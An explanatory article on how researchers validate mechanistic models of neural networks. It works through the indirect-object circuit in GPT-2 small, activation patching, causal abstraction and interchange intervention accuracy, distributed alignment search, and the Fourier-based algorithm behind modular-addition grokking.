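# Validating Mechanistic Models of Neural Networks

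## What a mechanistic model of a neural network claims

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Its developers design the training process but almost never know how the finished network does what it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by building mechanistic models, which describe the internal parts that produce a behaviour, what each part computes and how the parts connect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: taking the network apart into simpler pieces, forming hypotheses about what the pieces do, and testing those hypotheses. The third step is the most worrying because, according to the paper, people in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

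### A small transformer

Current language models are transformers, and GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer small enough to picture as a whole. It takes a text and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2 small has 50,257 of them according to *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), which still uses the model as its reference example. The scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

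A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay the same for every input afterwards. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its twelve layers. Activations are the numbers the network computes from one input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. A researcher can read the weights without running the network, but has to run it and record the activations separately for each input.

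The network first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, its embedding. Each layer then adds to these numbers, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

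A layer has two halves. The first has twelve attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one by comparing a "query" from the receiving position with a "key" from each possible source. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. A separate set of learned parameters determines what the head copies, and the copied content is called the "value". The second half is the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these neurons per layer, four times the width of the stream, which Elhage and colleagues give as the typical ratio. After the last layer, a final set of weights (the unembedding) converts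 the stream into logits.

That makes 144 heads and nearly 37,000 neurons. A component is any internal part that a researcher can record or alter, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of many activations.

### Behavioural and mechanistic models

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as an English speaker would. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built sentences of this type from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and ran the network on 100,000 of them. The network scored the indirect object (Mary) above the subject (John) 99.3% of the time. On average, the indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher than the subject's, which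 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. Most results on the task use this logit difference.

A behavioural model predicts outputs from inputs. One example is "GPT-2 small continues such sentences with the name that has occurred only once", which can be checked without examining the network's internals. But the rules "drop the name that occurs twice" and "drop the name that stands before the last verb" give the same answer on every sentence of this type, and a network could follow either. A mechanistic model must specify which rule the network uses. It describes what happens between input and output, so it also implies what would happen if somebody changed a part. If the network relies on repetition, disturbing whatever detects the repeated "John" should spoil the answer, whereas a network that relies on the verb may have no such detector to disturb.

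### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution while the network runs and measure how the output changes. They differ on what to put in place of the missing activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three choices: zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results in practice, perhaps because later components depend on the usual average. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical information and removed the information about which name repeats.

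Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher patches an activation from a run on a prompt about the capital of Italy into a run on a prompt about the capital of France. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation matters for the difference between the two prompts. The result doesn't show how the model handles what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching a clean activation into a run on a corrupted prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Both methods can mislead because their results depend on the replacement value and on how the output is scored.

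### The 2022 circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverers claim produces a given behaviour. The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI finds the names so far, discards any that occurs more than once, and outputs the remaining name. They found it by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that alters a head's influence on one chosen later component and holds the other heads fixed. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and S stands for the subject, John.

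| Group | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry the result to the last token and steer later heads away from "John" |
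| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is stronger for some groups than for others. It is good for the name movers, all three of which have a copying score above 95%, compared with under 20% for an average head. Three of the duplicate token and induction heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have such diffuse attention that the researchers who discovered them called them "fuzzy", and they list checks on these two groups that they had no time to run. When they ablated all three name movers at once, they expected performance on the task to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, the backup heads, had taken over the copying.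 They did not know why this happens, but suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

The circuit's 26 heads reproduce 87% of the full network's logit difference when every head outside the circuit is ablated. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it matches the whole network under a stated metric and ablation.

GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models in 2022, and the circuit is now mainly of historical interest. It is probably also the circuit that researchers have re-tested most. In 2026 alone, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used the published groups of heads as its reference, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used them as an outside test of a theory developed on larger models, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the task in six models,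 including LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen2.5.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"These heads detect the repeated name" can mean several things, and researchers often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the claims that information is present in a network, that the network uses it, that a particular part plays a particular role, and that the parts together form an organised mechanism.

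**The information is present.** The usual evidence for this claim is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, and little else. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recover linguistic properties even from networks that cannot use those properties for their task. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a probe that predicts from some layer when a chatbot will refuse a request. One may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.

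**The network uses the information.** Testing this claim requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value or connection while the network runs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures the damage to the main task. Damage alone is limited evidence, because almost any sizeable edit disturbs something. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an "expert" endorses a wrong option, then looked for a trace of that hint when the models later explained their answers. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations encoded the hint almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and editing along it had a clear effect, larger than that of a geometrically matched random direction. But a control direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of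 the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named.

**This part plays this role.** A component can matter, and hold the relevant information, without doing the job it is labeled with. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads that three mid-sized language models need for simple computations such as adding clock times. In one of the models, Qwen, ablating five heads badly damaged time arithmetic, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Yet this head carried something broader than the instruction "add". Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. None of the heads tested transferred its computation cleanly, although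 the tests covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task.

The S-inhibition heads did better on a comparable test. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and patched in activations from sentences that reversed or scrambled one or both. Let *p* be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and let *t* be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, scrambled or reversed name signal. The results fit

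logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

with an average error of 7% of the normal value. With both signals reversed the measured difference was −3.16, so the network now preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. This is much better evidence for a role than damage would be, because the role implied which way the output should move.

**These parts together are the mechanism.** This claim also covers the connections between the parts and the absence of anything else that matters. The IOI circuit is weakest on this claim. The team searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently, and found some that left the two as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the original value. So the full network uses something the circuit leaves out. The team also didn't intervene on the MLPs in their main experiments, although the network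 cannot do the task when every MLP after the first is removed.

### What counts as validation

Validating a mechanistic model means giving it a test it could fail. An attention pattern that looks right after the fact does not qualify, nor does an ablation that would have supported the model whatever the result. The claim must be definite enough to be wrong, and for claims in the form of a small program, there is a formal definition of when a network implements it. The experimenter must also commit to the analysis in advance. Eftekharizadeh fixed every control and decision rule before looking at the deciding data and analysed each test set once, reasoning that a success is not evidence if the researcher kept discarding methods until one worked.

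One of the two main tests is to alter the network's internals and see whether the output changes as the mechanistic model implies. Reversing the position signal was a test of this kind, because the network could still have answered "Mary".

The other is to predict behaviour that played no part in building the model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a short remark about Mary between the two clauses, so that each name occurred twice, and the share of sentences in which the network preferred John rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a remark about John, as a control for the extra length, left the share at 0.4%. These results clearly support the idea that repetition matters, and they count against the rival rule about the verb. They are much weaker evidence for the role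 of the 26 heads. The team conceded that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit, and they saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis did not cover. Taken literally, the three-step recipe leaves no name to output in these sentences, yet the network still preferred Mary in about three-quarters of them.

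## Stating the model so that evidence can contradict it

The three-step recipe for IOI doesn't specify an output when both names repeat, so it is unclear whether the network's preference for Mary in those sentences counts against the recipe. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding what they are claiming, and what would refute it, before running the test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes this part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield testable predictions.

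### What to write down before testing

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price and told it to say yes if the price was between two amounts, for example 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca gets about 85% of such prompts right. The table shows what a researcher should specify before claiming to know how Alpaca does this. All rows follow the study except the last, which is an illustration.

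| To fix in advance | Entry for the price-range task |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and metric | Alpaca's next token, "Yes" or "No"; share of correct answers |
| Population of inputs | Prices and bounds drawn at random from 0.00 to 9.99, with the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart |
| Kind of component | A subspace (a set of directions) of the activations at one token position and layer |
| Claimed roles | One subspace carries *above* (the price is over the lower bound), another carries *below* (the price is under the upper bound) |
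| Rival explanations | The network keeps the two bounds together and compares at the very end; or it finds the midpoint of the range and measures how far the price is from it |
| Failure | An interchange intervention accuracy (explained below) under 0.75 on new tests, or less than 0.10 ahead of the best rival |

The first two rows change what the experiment is about. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that the metric and the input from which researchers take replacement activations largely define the task. If the replacement sentence in IOI has a random name in place of one of the originals, the experiment shows how the network prefers Mary to a random name, not how it produces "Mary". The network also has to be good at the task. GPT-2 small answered only 6% of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions correctly, so it has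 hardly any skill to explain. Wu and colleagues kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca makes too many mistakes on narrower or wider ranges, so their mechanistic model doesn't cover those ranges.

According to Hu and colleagues, the kind of component a model uses is also a hypothesis. When a method finds something promising in single neurons, researchers tend to assume that the behaviour is organised at that level without checking the adjacent ones.

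The rival explanations matter most. Both rivals in the table and the favoured explanation predict correct answers to every price question, so only interventions can distinguish them. The researcher therefore has to work out what each explanation predicts for a given intervention.

### The formal version

A high-level causal model is a set of variables, each with a list of possible values and a rule for computing its value from the others. For the price-range task, with price *x*, lower bound *l* and upper bound *u*, it is only three lines long:

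*above* = (*x* ≥ *l*)
*below* = (*x* ≤ *u*)
answer = Yes if *above* and *below* are both true, otherwise No

An intervention on this model overrides a rule, for example by setting *above* to true regardless of the price. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weights as its rules. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines what it means for the network to implement the small model.

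The definition starts from an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable a part of the network and a way of reading the variable's value from that part. Activations not assigned to any variable are ignored. The alignment yields two maps, τ and ω. The map τ translates a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The map ω translates an intervention on the network into the corresponding high-level intervention, if there is one. In practice, researchers use ω in reverse, starting from a high-level intervention such as "set *above* to true" and looking for the matching change to the activations.

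Write N(*i*) for the state of the network under an intervention *i*, and H(*j*) for the state of the high-level model under an intervention *j*. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every *i* that ω covers,

τ(N(*i*)) = H(ω(*i*))

We compute the left side by changing the network, running it and translating the result. We compute the right side by translating the change first and then running the small model with that change. Both sides must give the same values.

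One practical problem is that nobody knows in advance which activations mean "*above* is true". The interchange intervention gets around this by borrowing them. It is activation patching from a source input into a base input, limited to the activations aligned with the variable and with a prediction attached, because the researcher makes the same swap in the high-level model and notes the answer it gives. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same answer:

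IIA = (number of swaps with matching answers) / (number of swaps)

IIA tests mechanism by swapping activations between different inputs. If every base served as its own source, the swaps would change nothing inside the network, and IIA would only measure agreement on ordinary inputs. But the theory does not specify which pairs of inputs to use, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so an IIA score means little without the rule for choosing them.

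Trying every swap is feasible only for toy networks. *Causal Abstraction* includes a hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and checks whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Three shapes in four slots give 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations of one base and one source, and 531,441 of one base and two sources.

### A swap worked by hand

Wu and colleagues give an example that separates the explanations well. The base prompt has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the price 1.50, which is too low, so *above* is false, *below* is true, and the answer is No. The source prompt has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the price 9.50, which is too high, so *above* is true, *below* is false, and the answer is again No.

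Copying *above* from the source into the base makes both variables true, because the base keeps its own *below*, so the high-level model predicts Yes. Neither prompt gives that answer by itself. If the copied activations carried the source's range, the network would compare the base's price, 1.50, with the range 3.50 to 8.50 and still answer No. If they carried the source's midpoint, 6.00, the price would be 4.50 away from it, more than half the width of the base's range (2.50), so the answer would also be No. It would also be No if they carried the source's price, its final answer or nothing relevant. A "Yes" from the network would therefore be good evidence that the copied activations carry *above*.

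The next table adds four more pairs. The network's answers are invented for the purpose of illustration.

| Base: range, price | Source: range, price | Answer before the swap | Prediction if the swap moves *above* | Prediction if it moves the range | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50–7.50, 1.50 | 3.50–8.50, 9.50 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2.50–7.50, 5.00 | 4.00–9.00, 3.00 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
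| 3.00–6.00, 8.00 | 1.00–5.00, 2.00 | No | No | No | No |
| 1.30–8.55, 3.50 | 2.00–6.00, 7.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4.00–7.00, 2.00 | 2.50–7.50, 5.00 | No | Yes | No | No |

The *above* explanation matches four answers out of five, for an IIA of 0.80. The range explanation still gets 0.60, even though it is wrong in two of the three rows where the predictions differ. It scores this high because it predicts the original answer in every row, so a swap that did nothing would have given it 1.00. A researcher should therefore choose pairs on which the explanations disagree, and find out what score each explanation would get from a meaningless swap.

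In the real study, Wu and colleagues searched for the best alignment separately for each of four high-level models. The model with both comparisons reached an IIA of 0.86, and one with *above* as its only internal variable reached 0.90. The midpoint model reached 0.70 and the range model 0.72. Swaps in randomly chosen subspaces gave about 0.50 for the first two models and about 0.60 for the others, so the midpoint and range models gained much less over their baseline. The *above*-only model doesn't really compete with the two-comparison model, since it just leaves the second comparison to the final step. It probably scored higher because finding one variable is easier than finding two at once.

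Alpaca's mistakes also limit these numbers, because the high-level model never makes any. An IIA of 0.86 is about the best one could expect from a network that is right 85% of the time. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) corrects for this by rescaling IIA so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the network's accuracy on the task. Rescaling Alpaca's results in a similar way, with the random subspaces as 0, gives about 1.0 for the two-comparison model and about 0.5 for the range model. The gap is clear, but a score of 0.5 for a model that the researchers reject is a reason for caution (a later section explains how wrong models can score well).

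### Learning where a variable sits

So far the example has assumed that the researcher knows which activations carry *above*. Looking for a neuron that carries it may fail even when the network does exactly what the high-level model describes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two neurons:

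*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network answers true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when *p* and *q* are both 1. Suppose the base input has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the source input has both equal to 1. Copying *p* from the source into the base should change the answer to true. But copying the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays false. Each neuron mixes the two inputs because the network stores them rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly *p*. Copying that coordinate and then rotating forward gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes true.

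Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples. It works in a loop:

1. Pick a base, a source and a variable, and compute the answer that the high-level model predicts after the swap.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations at the chosen place.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish, and measure how little probability it gives to the predicted answer.
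5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce that error, leaving the network and the high-level model untouched.

In a small network trained on the matching-pairs task, Geiger and colleagues found subspaces for the two equality variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. Wu and colleagues extended the method to also learn how many coordinates each variable needs. In Alpaca, successful alignments used 5 to 10% of the representation space.

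The flexibility that makes DAS useful also makes it easy to get misleading results. Alpaca's rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and training tunes them to match the high-level model's predictions. DAS could therefore find a direction that makes the network output "Yes" on the right training pairs, even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights and found that DAS could not raise IIA in small ones, but could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. In a random network of Alpaca's size, which cannot do the task, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about what one gets by always predicting the most common answer. They also found subspaces that pushed the output towards "dog" and "give". These effects disappeared on new kinds of prompts, where IIA fell to zero.

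This is why the pairs that test an alignment must be separate from those that trained it. The figure of 1.00 for the matching-pairs network comes from training pairs, so it shows that a subspace fits those pairs but not how well it generalizes to new ones. For Alpaca, Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples for training, another 200 to pick the best rotation during training, and 1,000 more for the test. Picking the best layer, position or training run also fits the data, and their headline scores are the highest across all three. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is stricter because it has a private test set that method developers never see, whose IOI sentences use names and objects absent from the public data.

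New pairs can still resemble the old ones too closely, so Wu and colleagues also trained an alignment for *above* on one fixed range, 5.49 to 8.49, and tested it on another, 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the new one, which makes it unlikely that the subspace simply encodes particular prices.

A low score is harder to interpret, because DAS can get stuck during training and misses variables that the network stores in a strongly nonlinear way. A low score is therefore evidence against the claim that this kind of component carries the variable at the places searched, but it doesn't show that the network never computes the variable.

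Even a perfect IIA can leave open what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues studied how BERT, an older language model, judges whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. They found a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between the two differing words (*taxi* implies *car*), with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split the subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so it held the two words and the relation was only implicit in them. The same attempt on the matching-pairs network had an IIA of only 0.51, so that network does seem to store "equal" itself. Most lists of rival hypotheses should include the possibility that a network stores the items being related but not the relation.

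### Axioms for the steps in between

IIA compares only final answers, so a high-level model can score well while its intermediate steps are wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms that also check the steps. The paper divides the network and the high-level program into the same number of stages. For each stage *i*, the researcher supplies a function αᵢ that computes the program's variables from the activations, and a function γᵢ that converts variables back into activations. IIA doesn't need γ because it always uses activations the network actually produced.

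Let *a*ᵢ be the network's activations after stage *i*, *s*ᵢ the program's variables after running stages 1 to *i* alone, Hᵢ the program's stage *i*, and Rᵢ the rest of the network after stage *i*. Each equation must hold for all but a small share ε of inputs from the stated population.

| Axiom | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(*a*ᵢ) = *s*ᵢ | A program that drifts away from the network as its errors build up |
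| 2. Component equivalence | αᵢ(*a*ᵢ) = Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(*a*ᵢ₋₁)) | A wrong description of one stage, even when that stage starts from the right values |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(*s*ᵢ)) = the network's answer | Variables that omit something the later stages need |
| 4. Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(*a*ᵢ₋₁)))) = the network's answer | A description of one stage that cannot stand in for it |

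Satisfying Axiom 2 does not guarantee Axiom 1, and satisfying Axiom 4 does not guarantee Axiom 3, because errors can add up across stages. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as half of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known study of modular addition had evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but none for Axioms 1 and 3.

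Their own test case is a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses of the form "this or that" over at most five true-or-false variables, and the network is right 99.76% of the time. In their account, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test assignments of true and false, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons fires. They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron fires whenever the formula holds under any assignment on that neuron's list. The detailed one uses decision trees, in which some assignments can also suppress a neuron.

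| Share of inputs on which the description fails | Simple | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons fire (Axioms 1 and 2) | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing the neurons without changing the answer (Axioms 3 and 4) | 0.3% | 1.3% |

By final answers alone, the simple description wins. Yet it is clearly the worse account of what the neurons do, and only the first two axioms catch this. (The percentages are upper confidence limits, a topic for a later section.)

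The axioms set no limit on ε, so they cannot rule out any model on their own. The researcher must decide whether 18.2% is acceptable, and should do so before seeing the result. The result also depends on the choice of reading and writing functions. Palumbo and colleagues' description of the first layer failed on 84.9% of inputs when they required the layer to preserve the order of the two parts of a clause, but matched on every test input when they ignored the order. Ignoring it is reasonable, since "this or that" means the same as "that or this". Their γ for the neurons also writes in an activation larger than the firing threshold, and without the larger activation the detailed description changed 24.9% of the network's answers.

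The most troubling case is modular addition, where the middle stage produces continuous numbers. The program matched the network perfectly when two states counted as equal if they led to the same later results, but it failed on essentially every input when the numbers had to agree after rounding to one decimal place. The first criterion comes close to checking only the output again, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that it limits what Axioms 1 and 2 can validate. They regard the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The definition of "the same state" therefore belongs in the written statement, next to the metric.

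### Separate evidence for each step

Hu and colleagues list five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Principles 2 to 4 distinguish between presence, use, role and organisation. Applying the list to the Alpaca study shows where the evidence is strong and where it is lacking.

Every result depends partly on how one measures it. Wu and colleagues controlled for this well by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. IIA for the two-comparison model at one central position fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so swapping alone does not produce the high scores.

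Principle 1 concerns the kind of component. The study tested many positions and layers but only linear subspaces, so it gives little reason to prefer them to attention heads or neurons in Alpaca. The swaps are direct evidence that Alpaca uses these subspaces (Principle 2), because they change its output. The comparison with the midpoint and range models is good evidence for specific roles (Principle 3), but it cannot exclude explanations that nobody thought of.

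The study is weakest on organisation (Principle 4). Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca completes the comparisons around layer 10, shortly after reading the price, and later copies them to the last token. They infer this from where swaps succeed, but they did not block the supposed copying to see whether the answer got worse. Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that provides this kind of evidence. Before a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain are active. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side can evidently hold the plan and restore the other, which recordings of the two sides could not have shown.

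Principle 5 concerns what stays the same when conditions or implementations change. Wu and colleagues put irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" before the prompt, and in another test they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 in each test. But Alpaca is the only trained network in the study, so the study doesn't show whether another model that solves the task would make the same two comparisons.

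## Combining evidence from weights, activations, interventions and training

The evidence that Alpaca compares a price with two bounds comes almost entirely from swapping activations in one trained network. Researchers can also examine the weights, record activations without changing them, follow a network through training, and repeat the analysis on networks trained from other random seeds (which set the random numbers that training starts from). The main reason to combine these kinds of evidence is that each is prone to different errors.

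| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the network is able to compute, whatever the input | Which of these computations matter in practice | Finding a structure that later parts ignore |
| Recorded activations and probes | That information is present at some place | Whether the network uses it | Taking a decodable variable for a used one |
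| Sparse autoencoders | Candidate components that are easier to interpret than neurons | Whether the network computes with the same units | Treating one of many possible decompositions as the true one |
| Interventions | That a component affects the output, and how | What the component does, unless rival explanations predict different effects | Taking damage for a role, or compensation for irrelevance |
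| Training history | When a mechanism appears relative to the behaviour | Whether one causes the other | Reading cause into two curves that move together |
| Other seeds | Which parts of the model recur | Whether they recur under other architectures or training settings | Presenting a detail of one run as the solution to the task |

The error with probes can also occur in studies of the brain. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

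A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at which inputs activate each direction, or "feature", and name it accordingly. According to Hu and colleagues, these features are not the only way to decompose the activations, and individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders even when the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. It is therefore safer to train several autoencoders and make claims only about what recurs. A feature's name is still a hypothesis about its role, and researchers need to intervene on the network to test it.

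Interventions can understate or overstate a component's importance. In the IOI circuit, backup heads can compensate for an ablated head and so hide its importance. Zebra finches, another of Hu and colleagues' examples, illustrate overstatement. Silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with a permanent lesion there soon recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs the regions downstream, so its effect overstates the silenced region's role in singing.

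### Adding on a clock

The best-known case that combines all these kinds of evidence, apart from sparse autoencoders, is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 (it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a delayed jump known as grokking.

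The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues propose is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart. To add 5 and 4, the algorithm adds their angles, 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees. That is the position of 2, which equals 9 modulo 7.

The network stores each number as a point rather than an angle. Writing *w* for the step of 51.4 degrees, the number 5 is the point (cos 5*w*, sin 5*w*) = (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). Two identities from school trigonometry give the point for the sum:

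cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Here they give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97, which is the point for 2. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The network can compute this score easily because it equals cos *w*(*a*+*b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a*+*b*) sin *wc*, where cos *wc* and sin *wc* are fixed numbers that it can store as weights.

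One circle separates neighbouring answers poorly, so the network uses several, with different step sizes. At frequency 2 the step is twice as large, and the numbers go around the circle twice. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
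| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The extra circles increase the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, and they matter even more with a modulus of 113. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

### What each kind of evidence contributed

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the embedding, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, reproduce these output weights with an error under 0.55%. This is strong evidence that the network computes with waves. The sixth frequency shows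 how a probe can mislead, since a probe on the embedding would find it easily even though later parts of the network make little use of it.

The output weights don't show how the network combines *a* and *b*. For that, the team recorded the neurons' activations and measured them along the ten directions. Along the direction for the cosine of frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos *wa* cos *wb* − 43.6 sin *wa* sin *wb*

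where *w* is now the step for frequency 14. The first identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these nearly are. A single multiple of cos *w*(*a*+*b*) explained 93.2% of the variance along this direction, meaning the variation from one input to another, and similar formulas explained 93.5 to 98.2% along the other nine.

Interventions then tested whether the network depends on these waves. The table gives the loss, which is low when the network assigns high probability to the correct answer. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

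| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of waves | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the waves in *a*+*b* in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
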